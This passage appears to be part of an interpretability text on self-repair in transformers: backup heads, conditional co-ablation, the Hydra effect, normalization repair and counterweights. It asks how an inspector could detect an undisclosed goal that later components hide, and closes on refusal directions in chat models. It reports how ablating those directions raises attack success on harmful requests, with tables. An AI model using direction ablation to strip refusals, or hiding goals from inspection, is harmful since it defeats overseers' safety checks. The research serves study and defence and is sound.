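*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gives an example in which the circuit and the full model agree. The model learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum, so it answers 3 + 3 with 7. When the researchers removed either of two groups of heads, both the circuit and the full model went back to answering 6.

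A circuit of 26 heads has more than 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could test only some of them. Removing random subsets, or one class of heads at a time, gave small gaps. But when they used a greedy search, building up a subset by adding the most damaging head they could find at each step, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's margin. These subsets mixed heads with different roles, and Wang and colleagues could not explain what they had in common. The full circuit did no better on this search than the simpler one without backups. So even after adding the eight backups, they had not found everything that drives the behaviour.

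*Minimality* guards against padding the circuit with irrelevant heads. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads in it for which this difference is large:

|F(C ∖ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C ∖ K)|

The set K matters because a backup may have almost no effect while the name movers are working. Some backups have only a small effect even when the name movers are removed. Removing one backup lowered the margin from 0.45 to 0.41 after the name movers, the negative heads and the other backups had already been removed. For every head in the circuit, removing it changed the margin by at least 1% of the margin's original value in at least one such test.

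All of these scores depend on how the researchers remove the heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same, and that small changes can alter a circuit's score considerably. Differences in procedure may be one reason why removing the name movers reduced the margin by 5% in Wang and colleagues' experiment and by 11% in Gong and colleagues'.

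A circuit can also score well on a task without behaving like the full model. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a set of 189 heads that performs better alone than the intact model does, because some of the heads outside the set lower the model's performance.

The criteria also cover only the sentences the researchers test. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that repeated the correct name, such as "Mary had a good day", the margin fell to 1.23 and the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. They had predicted this kind of failure because the circuit relies on detecting duplicate names, but they say they don't fully understand what happens on these inputs.

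### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues came across the backups when they removed the name movers and looked at what had changed. Gong and colleagues turned this into a general procedure called *conditional co-ablation*. The analyst supplies a primary set of components already known to matter, which in the IOI case is the three name movers. The procedure then has four steps.

1. Remove one other head from the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
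2. Put that head back and remove the whole primary set. The output of this damaged model becomes the new baseline.
3. Remove the same head from the damaged model and measure how much the output changes from the new baseline.
4. Subtract the first change from the second to get the head's growth, and rank all the heads by it.

An irrelevant head has little effect in either condition, so its growth is close to zero. A head that matters equally in both conditions also has zero growth, however important it is. Only heads that matter more once the primary set is removed rank highly. Ranking the 141 heads for the IOI circuit takes 283 runs over the test sentences, plus one run of the intact model. The procedure takes a few seconds on a single graphics processor.

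The size of a change takes the whole vocabulary into account, not only the two names. If the intact model gives token i the probability pᵢ, and removing a head changes that token's logit by vᵢ, the size is

E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

where v̄ is the average change, weighted by the same probabilities. This is the variance of the changes. Shifting every logit by the same amount gives E = 0, as it should, because such a shift leaves the probabilities as they were.

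### Why the intact network may not reveal a backup

Gong and colleagues prove two propositions about the method. Proposition 1 concerns a perfectly dormant backup, which is one that can be removed from the intact model without changing anything. In the intact model, such a backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same effect when removed, and the same effect when changed slightly. They then cannot be distinguished by any score based only on these three measurements.

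A small network based on their proof illustrates this. Let the margin between two names be

margin = 2 × [q + (1 − q) × b]

where q is the primary component, b is the backup, and a third component n plays no part. In the intact network all three equal 1, and removing one sets it to 0.

| Components removed | Margin |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| b | 2 |
| n | 2 |
| q | 2 |
| q and n | 2 |
| q and b | 0 |

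While q equals 1, the formula multiplies b by zero, so no change to b, small or large, has any effect. Changes to n have no effect either. The two differ only after q is removed, when removing b lowers the margin by 2 and removing n still does nothing. If the two names are the only possible tokens, a margin of 2 gives the correct name a probability of 0.88. The growth score for b is then 0.88 × 0.12 × 2², or about 0.42, and the score for n is 0.

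A head might back up one name mover, or it might matter only when two or all three are missing. The three name movers form seven such combinations, and the head can interact differently with each. Proposition 2 states that the change in the head's effect exactly equals the sum of all seven interactions, so the analyst doesn't have to measure them separately. However, she can't recover the individual interactions from the sum, and some may cancel out. Gong and colleagues also tried a version that used only the interactions with single name movers, but it took twice as many runs and did slightly worse.

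Proposition 1 is a statement about what is possible. The backups in GPT-2 Small aren't perfectly dormant, since they directly contribute 0.57 to the intact margin. The proposition also doesn't cover measurements that compare components with each other. Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers in the intact model, and this ranking identified the backups almost as well as conditional co-ablation did.

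### How well the method finds the backups

Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against Wang and colleagues' list of eight backup heads. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Removing heads one at a time from the intact model | 0.603 |
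| Best standard attribution method on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtracting the earlier effect | 0.758 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers, intact model | 0.93 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |

Most of the improvement over the third row comes from the subtraction, which discards heads that were important all along. Although the AUC is 0.941, only four of the eight backups are in the method's top eight, and about six are in its top twenty.

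Some of these apparent errors may be real backups, given how Wang and colleagues chose their eight. Gong and colleagues used the intact model alone to make a second list, of heads that attend to the correct name and copy it but contribute little. Two of the five heads on that list were new, and the list as a whole passed a separate test of whether its heads compensate. On this list, conditional co-ablation scored 0.983, while removing heads one at a time scored 0.444, which is worse than chance.

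They also checked that the heads in the top eight compensate. After removing the name movers, they fixed the outputs of these eight heads at their values in the intact model, so that the heads couldn't respond to the removal. The margin fell by a further 0.90. Doing the same to Wang and colleagues' eight lowered it by 0.57, and doing it to random sets of eight lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation.

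Adding the method's top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. Adding eight random heads instead gave 0.50, and a circuit that includes the documented backups scores 0.30. This test is much easier than Wang and colleagues' criterion, because it compares the circuit with the model only after removing the three name movers, whereas the large gaps in the earlier study came from a search over many removals. A low score also doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, reduced incompleteness to 0.18, even though only one of the eight heads it chose was a documented backup.

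Gong and colleagues also compared removing the name movers together with the method's top eight heads to removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two margins differed by 0.99 on average, against 1.24 for random heads. They call this a close match, but 0.99 is large relative to the intact margin of 2.57. The output probabilities as a whole, however, agreed considerably better than with random heads.

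### Starting from the wrong heads

The results so far assumed that the analyst already knew about the name movers. To test how much this matters, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that most resembled the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. When these sets replaced the name movers as the primary set, the method recovered the backups with an AUC of only 0.40 ± 0.13, slightly worse than a random ranking. So the method depends on which heads the analyst removes, and removing others that do similar damage isn't enough.

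The analyst doesn't need the complete primary set. Starting from one name mover gave an AUC of 0.94. Adding heads from outside the circuit lowered the AUC more, and it fell to 0.74 when four of them were added to the three name movers.

An inspector with one verified component of the disclosed goal could use this method to look for others that take over when it is removed, but the method would not help her find an unrelated goal. In the earlier cooperation example, the score was 2·h₁ − 5·h₂, where h₁ was the disclosed direction and h₂ was the undisclosed goal. If she happens to test an input on which h₂ is active, removing h₂ changes the score by 5 whether or not she has removed h₁ first. Because this effect does not grow when h₁ is removed, the method ranks h₂ alongside components that do nothing.

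An undisclosed goal could show up if it competed with the disclosed one. In the maze network, the mouse generally went to the corner once it ignored the cheese, so components that serve the corner goal might well matter more after the cheese signal is removed. But the inspector could not tell from a high growth score whether she had found a second copy of the disclosed goal or a rival to it.

### Tests beyond the name task

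No other circuit has a documented list of backups, so Gong and colleagues had to test the method less directly elsewhere. In GPT-2 Small, they removed four groups of heads on three kinds of prompt and measured how much each remaining head compensated. The method's ranking agreed with this measurement in 11 of the 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1.

Gong and colleagues also tried eight models from six other families, with up to about 8 billion parameters. The primary set in each was four induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by looking up what came next the last time. Removing ten more heads chosen by the method always did more damage than removing ten at random, about 6.7 times as much on average across the families. However, a standard attribution method that doesn't use the damaged model averaged 6.9 times. The measure is also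 questionable, because more damage doesn't mean that the method has found the backups. They make this point about the IOI task, where removing eight heads chosen by the attribution method cut accuracy to 18%, while removing the real backups left it at 71%. None of those eight heads was a real backup.

They list three limitations: they could check the method against known backups only in this one circuit, somebody else has to supply the primary set, and their main experiments cover only attention heads. Wang and colleagues also left most of the network's other parts out of their circuit. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first had little effect on performance at the task, but knocking out all of them together made the model prefer the wrong name.

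Some circuits seem to have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how four models, including GPT-2, represent whether something is alive. The researchers removed the circuit they had found in each model, then ran the same search on what was left. The best replacement reproduced less than 0.05% of the original behaviour. They caution that the search could have missed a backup spread over many connections.

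## The Hydra effect in larger language models

The backup heads in GPT-2 Small make up for three missing heads in one grammatical task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a language model more than 50 times as large when it answered factual questions. When they removed one layer of attention heads, a later attention layer could become more important and make up part of the loss. They named this effect after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off, but they concede that the name isn't quite accurate, partly because removing a layer still weakens the answer on average.

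### Direct, total and compensatory effects

A transformer adds the output of every layer to the residual stream, so the final logit of a token is roughly a sum. Write Y for that logit and c for the amount each layer adds to it directly, counting attention layers and MLP layers separately:

Y = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

The sum is exact only if the model's final normalization step, which rescales the stream, uses a fixed scale. Suppose a researcher now ablates layer k. The *direct effect* is the change in the logit when every other layer keeps its original output:

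DE = Y(k ablated, other layers held at their intact values) − Y(intact)

The *total effect* is the change when the later layers can respond:

TE = Y(k ablated) − Y(intact)

The *compensatory effect* adds up those responses, where c′ is a layer's contribution after the ablation:

CE = Σ (c′ₗ − cₗ), over every layer l after k

With the scale fixed, the total effect of removing a layer is the sum of its direct effect and the compensatory effect. If a layer contributed 2 logits and the later layers together add 1.4 more after it is removed, the direct effect is −2, the compensatory effect is +1.4 and the total effect is −0.6. In GPT-2 Small, path patching measured the direct effects of the name mover heads, while knocking the heads out measured their total effect.

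McGrath and colleagues found that, in most layers and on most prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's own contribution and can also disrupt later layers that use its output.

### Ablating every layer of a 7-billion-parameter model

"The Hydra Effect" studied a 7-billion-parameter model based on the design of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model. The researchers gave it 1,209 prompts that each stop just before a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and recorded the logit of the token that the intact model rated most likely. They then ablated each attention layer and each MLP layer, one at a time, by replacing its output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They averaged over 15 replacements to reduce noise.

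In the examples shown in "The Hydra Effect", ablating an attention layer with a large direct effect, such as layer 18, made attention layer 20 contribute much more than before. The other attention layers hardly changed, so the response to the ablation came from a specific place in the network, as it did with the backup heads.

Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. Ablating an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct effect, since early layers mostly supply information to later ones. Ablating one of the last layers had only a direct effect, because few layers remained to compensate.

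McGrath and colleagues also report that compensation explained 92% of the variance at layer 23 of 32. This figure measures how closely the compensation followed the size of the loss from prompt to prompt, not the share of the logit that was restored. That share is the slope of the line relating compensation to loss, which was below 1 at every layer after the 13th.

### Takeover and eased suppression

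MLP layers provided part of the compensation, but in a different way from the attention layers. Many late MLP layers lower the logit of the token the model currently favours, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After they removed an attention layer that promoted the token, these MLP layers lowered its logit by less. The negative name movers in GPT-2 Small respond in much the same way.

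A two-part network shows why both mechanisms can hide a deletion. Let the output be

y = x + f(x, u)

where u is the input and x is a component that normally equals u. With complete erasure, f = −x, so y is always 0. With complete takeover, f is 0 while x is intact and u when x is missing, so y is always u. Deleting x changes nothing in either network. But the output of the takeover network still carries the signal after the deletion, while the output of the erasure network never carried it.

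An inspector would want to know whether she was seeing takeover or eased suppression. Takeover means that another component can supply the same answer, so removing the known one is a poor safeguard. Eased suppression only reduces how much is subtracted from the remaining contributions, without adding a new source of the answer. This effect reaches its limit when the suppression drops to zero.

Attention layers produced most of the response after ablations early in the network, but at layer 23 almost all of it came from the MLP layers. The 92% therefore mostly reflects weaker suppression by the MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues studied whole layers, so they could not show which heads or neurons were responsible.

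### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic edit, and factual prompts cover little of what a language model does. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) instead removed one attention head at a time and used ordinary text from training data. Their main experiment tested every head of Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on a million tokens. They repeated it on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

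They define self-repair as the part of the change in the correct token's logit that the head's own direct effect does not account for:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablating it should lower the logit by 0.5, but the measured drop is only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the network has offset 60% of the expected drop. This definition of self-repair includes every change after the ablation, whereas the compensatory effect counts only changes in the later layers' outputs.

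Many heads in the later layers of every model showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where they mattered most. Rushing and Nanda call the process imperfect because ablating a head still lowered the correct token's logit on average over ordinary text. They call it noisy because the amount of repair varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens the network restored almost nothing, while on others it restored so much that the model predicted the right token better without the head. One head in Pythia-410M made substantial direct contributions, but their size had no clear relation to the damage from removing it.

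They also traced erasure to individual neurons. When they ablated one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. But the neurons responsible changed with the prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and largely cancelled out, so a few neurons do not account for the whole response.

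Erasure also raises a problem with the definition of self-repair. Suppose component P adds 1 to a logit and component N responds to P by subtracting 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Deleting P also ends N's response, so the logit falls by 0.3 and the formula gives 0.7 of self-repair, even though nothing has taken over P's role. If we count N's response as part of P's effect, that effect is only 0.3, and the ablation measured it correctly.

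### Repair by normalization

Some repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale S that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Components that support the same token tend to write in similar directions. Removing one of them usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the logit for a head with no components after it:

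Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

If the correct token has a logit of 10, a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and the scale ratio S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. The expected change was −0.5, so the 2% change in scale produces 0.19 of self-repair.

They could isolate this effect in some Pythia models, where a head in the last layer has no other component after it. The size of the effect depended on how they ablated the head. On the tokens where one such head mattered most, the scale fell 91% of the time when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% of the time when they replaced it with its average output, and every time when they replaced it with zero. Zeroing another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been supporting the token.

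Across many layers, normalization restored around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a rough indication because some ratios were so extreme that the researchers had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100%. Rescaling multiplies all the centred logits by the same factor, so it can make the model more confident in the token that now ranks first, but it can't return a token that has lost first place to the top.

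### Compensation without a switch

Ahmad and colleagues think the compensating parts already oppose the signal before an ablation removes it. Deleting the signal cannot test this, because it compares only two states of the network, so they varied the signal gradually.

They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. For every true statement they wrote a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. They set the core to

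core = m − (λ/2)Δ

where m is the midpoint between its values on the two paired statements and Δ is the difference between those values. At λ = 1 the core has its normal value. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true from false, and at λ = −1 it takes its value from the opposite statement.

At each setting they measured the contribution E of some later part of the network. They replaced that part's activation with its value on the paired statement and recorded how much support for the correct verdict disappeared. A negative E means that the part was working against the verdict. They found that the contribution changes approximately in a straight line:

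E(λ) = own + γλ

Here γ is the strength of the part's connection to the core, and "own" is what the part contributes when the core is neutral. A part with negative γ is a *counterweight*, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A part with positive γ is a *relay*, which passes the signal on. The fitted lines for two counterweights in Mistral-7B give these values, in logits.

| Core setting | Neuron in layer 31: E = −0.393 − 0.398λ | Neuron in layer 24: E = 0.095 − 0.093λ |
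|---|---|---|
| Normal, λ = 1 | −0.791 | +0.002 |
| Neutral, λ = 0 | −0.393 | +0.095 |
| Reversed, λ = −1 | +0.005 | +0.188 |

The layer 31 neuron opposes the verdict in the intact model, and opposes it less as the core's signal fades. Someone who compared only the first and last rows would see its contribution rise by 0.8 and might call it a backup. The layer 24 neuron is harder to notice because its two terms cancel almost exactly in the intact model.

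### How well the straight line holds up

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 parts that lie after the core and found reliable slopes for 68 of them (52 counterweights and 16 relays). The test checked only whether each slope differed from zero, so it does not show that the 68 parts follow a straight line. The researchers chose the 81 parts for having weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

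A test on new settings gives better evidence about the shape. After fitting each line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, the researchers measured the parts at λ = ½ and −½. The lines predicted the new values with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 (1 would be perfect), depending on the model. Their typical error was 9% of the range over which a part's contribution varied.

But both new settings lie between old ones, so any smooth curve might predict the responses there well. Joining neighbouring measurements with straight segments gave about a quarter of the single straight line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The results are evidence against a component that stays off until the signal falls below a threshold, but they do not favour the straight line over other smooth curves. Most responses levelled off beyond λ = −1, and Ahmad and colleagues claim only that the law holds between −1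 and 1.

They also looked for the connections in the weights by comparing the direction that the core writes to the residual stream with the directions that each part reads from it. Parts whose reading directions matched more closely tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. An analyst could therefore list likely compensators without running the network, but could not tell counterweights from relays this way or detect a connection that works through attention patterns. The match also predicts how much a part matters in the intact model about as well as it predicts γ, so it may reflect the part's general importance.

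In GPT-2 Small, a negative name mover has by far the steepest slope, at −0.89, while the steepest among the backup name movers is −0.13. Two heads that Wang and colleagues list as backups had slopes that Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. Most of the measured response in GPT-2 Small was therefore reduced suppression.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* reports that ablating the heads that retrieve the correct name in six Pythia models made the backup heads contribute more. Leaving the retrieving heads running but removing their output from the input of selected later heads had little effect on the backup heads, while the suppressing heads suppressed less. The suppressing heads therefore seem to react to the missing signal itself, and the backup heads to wider changes in the computation. The total effect could still change smoothly with the size of the loss, but its route would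 be longer than a single connection from the retrieving heads to the backup heads.

The affine law may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, because ordinary ablation methods place the core at a different λ on every prompt. In a balanced pool of true and false statements, a replacement from a statement with the same truth value leaves the core close to normal, while one from a statement with the opposite truth value reverses it. Even replacing the core with its average can put it far outside the usual range when the paired values are close together, and in one case λ reached a magnitude of 5.1. Ahmad and colleagues did not test this prediction on Rushing and Nanda's heads.

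In these experiments, normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the parts checked. This doesn't conflict with the earlier estimate of around 30%, because deleting a signal usually shortens the stream, while reversing it replaces one output with another and doesn't necessarily shorten the stream.

### Silent parts that a small change can reveal

An inspector can detect counterweights while the model is still intact. Removing the layer 31 neuron, for example, strengthens the verdict. Removing the layer 24 neuron would have almost no effect, but she could still detect its slope by moving the core halfway to neutral (λ = ½), which raises the neuron's contribution from 0.002 to 0.049.

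The perfectly dormant backup in the previous section's small network has the same form. When the primary component has strength q, the backup b contributes 2 × (1 − q). This is 0 in the intact network, where q = 1, and 0.2 when q is lowered to 0.9. An inspector who weakened the primary slightly and then tested the other parts would find b without deleting the primary.

This test would miss a backup with a true threshold. If the backup did nothing until q fell below 0.3, small changes to the primary would not activate it, and she would need a large ablation to see it. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule out parts like this. Apart from the GPT-2 Small test, they studied only one kind of judgement, at a single token.

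### Why self-repair arises

It seems wasteful for a model to compensate for ablations, since it never loses a layer in normal use. Wang and colleagues suggested that the cause might be dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely too heavily on any of them. But the Chinchilla model developed the Hydra effect without any dropout, so dropout isn't necessary, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

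McGrath and colleagues instead conjecture that if training updates occasionally damage a component by accident, networks that tolerate the damage would do better during training, even if the tolerance is useless afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and have not tested it.

Rushing and Nanda favour an explanation of self-repair that also applies when no part of the network is damaged. On their iterative inference hypothesis, the residual stream holds an estimate of the answer, and many layers reduce whatever error remains in it. For example, a head that can copy a name does so if the name is still missing, but does less if an earlier head has already copied it. The hypothesis fits the finding that the heads known as backup name movers also copy names in other kinds of text. The results were mixed when Rushing and Nanda added the output of heads in GPT-2 Medium back into their own input,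 because some heads then contributed less but others strengthened their output. Heads that perform basic operations, such as looking up the previous token, did not seem to benefit from self-repair.

Eased suppression could have a simpler origin. Partway through the layers of the four smaller Pythia models, the prediction favours the correct name over the wrong one by more than the final answer does. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* suggests that suppressing heads develop to correct this overshoot, and that compensation is a side effect. In the available training runs, overshoot and suppression broadly developed together. However, the average overshoot disappears when the correct name is compared with all other tokens instead of just the wrong name.

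These explanations can all be partly true, because self-repair is a measured effect that several mechanisms produce. Ahmad and colleagues found the same counterweights in the models before instruction tuning, so instruction tuning did not create them. Their law describes how the parts respond, but not why training produced them.

### Less repair in larger models

The 70% figure from McGrath and colleagues does not hold for every large language model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* compares Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order, on the task of picking the right name. The researchers reduced the retrieval heads' direct contribution by about 0.8 logits in each model and measured how far the margin between the two names fell. In a further run, they held the main compensating heads, both backup and suppressing, at their original outputs so that these heads couldn't respond.

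| Model | Contribution removed | Drop in margin | Drop when the heads could not respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

A negative drop means that the margin grew. The three smaller models compensated for the whole loss and slightly more. The two largest compensated for only about a third, partly because larger models suppress the correct name less. Suppression lowers the margin by 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B model, so the 12B model has much less suppression to reduce.

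The last column shows that the largest models still compensate. In Pythia-12B, preventing the response raised the drop from 0.58 to 1.02, but the contributions of all its remaining attention heads, apart from the suppressing ones, rose by only 0.07 in total. The paper suggests, without testing it, that the response is spread over more heads and that some of their changes cancel. An inspector who looked only at the net change could miss heads that were preserving the behaviour.

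Factors other than size also affect how much of the loss a model restores. Pythia-6.9B restored about 32% and the Chinchilla model about 70%, although they have about the same number of parameters. The experiments differed in task, training, and whether the researchers removed heads or whole layers.

Repair also depends on the kind of damage. With the retrieval heads' weights stored at 4-bit precision, a common way to shrink a model, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B. When a random half of the heads was removed, average repair was close to zero and showed no clear trend with size. Removing that many heads can also remove the ones that would have compensated. How much of a behaviour survives an ablation therefore depends on the model and on what else the ablation disturbs.

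### Reading an ablation that changes nothing

Suppose an inspector deletes the direction that a developer says represents an agent's cooperative goal, and the agent keeps cooperating. Three different explanations would fit this result. The direction may have been irrelevant. It may have mattered a great deal, with later components making up for its loss through takeover, reduced suppression or a change of scale. Or an independent copy may have been enough all along, as in the max network.

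She can narrow this down by repeating the deletion with the later components held at their original outputs. If the behaviour disappears, the direction had a large direct effect and some later components were compensating for its loss. Releasing the components a few at a time would show which of them were compensating. If the behaviour survives, the direction may be irrelevant, or another source may already be enough without it. The direction may also act through later components and so have little direct effect, as with the early layers of the Chinchilla model.

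A successful steering test does not show how much later components compensate for the change. Steering toward cooperation adds to the signal and removes nothing, so later components have no loss to make up. Some components may counteract the added signal, but the developer can increase the steering strength until the behaviour changes. Steering away from cooperation can provoke compensation, but if the agent defects anyway, the developer counts the test as a success and has no reason to measure how much compensation the steering overcame.

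None of these experiments tested for another goal. They show the same function returning after an ablation, mostly when the model recalls facts, judges statements or predicts the next token. Their scoring would also have hidden another goal. McGrath and colleagues tracked the token that the intact model already favoured, and Rushing and Nanda tracked the correct one. If an ablation had released another tendency that favoured a different token, the tracked logit would probably have fallen further, and the researchers would have recorded weaker repair or what Rushing and Nanda call downstream breakage, which they set aside. To find an undisclosed goal through ablation, an inspector would have to record what the network does instead, as well as how much of the original behaviour survives.

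## Refusal in chat models: one direction steers it, several carry it

Developers train chat models to decline harmful requests. These refusals are easy to recognise, so researchers have used them to test how much of a behaviour one direction can control. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) described one direction in each of 13 open chat models as "both necessary and sufficient for refusal". Later studies agree that one direction can steer refusal, but have found other directions that contribute to it and kinds of refusal that persist without the first one.

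### The 2024 result

The 13 models came from five families and had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Arditi and colleagues computed mean-difference directions between harmful and harmless instructions at many places in the network. They kept the direction that worked best when added and when removed, and that changed little else.

Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. With the direction removed, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers.

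There were good reasons to think this result was complete. It included an ablation, which many steering demonstrations lack, and the ablation covered every layer and every token, so later layers could not restore the direction through self-repair. The edited models also kept nearly all of their accuracy on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so the edit had not broken them in general. Their accuracy did fall on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions that includes some questions close to topics models refuse.

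But the ablation test used only harmful requests, and the search would have returned one direction even if several would have worked. In the same paper, the edited Llama-2 70B gave harmful answers to another set of harmful requests 63% of the time without its default system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and 4% with it. Unless the replies with the prompt were harmless for some reason other than refusal, something outside the ablated direction was still producing refusals. The Qwen models showed no such gap.

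Arditi and colleagues presented their work as an existence proof and said it was unclear what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger, for instance, rather than refusal itself.

### Searching for more directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it step by step so that adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests, while ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests and leave its replies to harmless ones unchanged.

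They compared the resulting directions with mean-difference directions in seven models. The figures below are attack success rates in per cent, based on how harmful a judge model rated the replies to 100 harmful requests.

| Model | No edit | Mean-difference direction ablated | Optimised direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.5 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 79.1 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.9 | 79.7 | 80.3 |
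| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.4 | 53.1 | 53.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 8.4 | 68.5 | 67.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.1 | 69.2 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 4.9 | 76.2 | 75.7 |

The optimised and mean-difference directions did about equally well, but ablating the optimised ones caused a drop in TruthfulQA accuracy that was about 40% smaller on average. So the mean-difference directions probably included something besides refusal.

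Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions of directions. A *concept cone* is the set of all vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular vectors of length one. With two such vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The researchers optimised the vectors so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, and tested 256 random directions from each cone.

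The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the weakest directions in a cone became less effective at removing refusal as the number of dimensions grew. In Gemma 2 2B, their performance dropped markedly at five dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers per token in the 14B model, against 1,536 in the 1.5B model). Almost all directions still produced refusal when the researchers added them, even in cones where many failed to remove it.

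A cone doesn't prove that a model has several refusal mechanisms. Suppose refusal depends only on one direction, r, which lies halfway between two perpendicular vectors, at 45° to each. Adding either vector moves the activation along r by 71% of the added length, the cosine of 45°. Ablating either vector from an activation that lies along r removes 50% of its component along r, the square of that cosine. Both vectors could therefore control refusal through the same mechanism, and adding either one would work better than ablating it.

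### Directions that do not affect each other

Perpendicular directions can also belong to a single chain of computation. An early layer might write one direction, and a later layer might read it and write the other. Ablating the first direction would then remove both. Wollschläger and colleagues saw signs of this when they optimised a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the mean-difference direction. Ablating either direction weakened the other in later layers.

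They therefore set a stricter condition, *representational independence*. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Directions a and b are representationally independent if, at every layer in question, the activation x satisfies both of these equations:

cos(x, a) = cos(x with b ablated, a)

cos(x, b) = cos(x with a ablated, b)

These equations mean that ablating one direction does not change how strongly the activations express the other. The search penalised departures from them over the first 90% of the layers, so the directions it found satisfy them approximately. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating either the mean-difference direction or its independent partner barely affected how the model represented the other.

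Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions that were independent of the mean-difference direction and of each other. Ablating these directions weakened refusal far more than ablating random vectors did, but each further direction tended to have a smaller effect. They suggest that the effect could shrink because each new direction has to satisfy more constraints, which makes the optimisation harder, or because a model has only a few directions that contribute to refusal independently. Their results don't show which explanation is right.

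In Gemma 2 2B, they also ablated several independent directions at once. The attack success rate rose with each one, and with four or more it exceeded the rate for the mean-difference direction alone. Combining mean-difference directions from different layers did not produce a similar increase. These results are better evidence than the cones that the directions contribute separately, because a second edit that only repeated the first should add little.

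A small example shows how several directions can each pass both of the 2024 tests. Suppose a model refuses when three signals add up to at least 1, and a harmful request gives them the values 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The total is 1.2, and removing any one signal brings it below 1. On a harmless request all three are 0, and adding 1 to any of them causes a refusal. Each signal is therefore necessary and sufficient on these requests, but none is the only one that is. If a more blatant request sets all three to 0.6, removing one leaves 1.2 and the model still refuses, so two must be removed to prevent the refusal. The intact model uses all three signals, so they are not spare copies like those in the max network.

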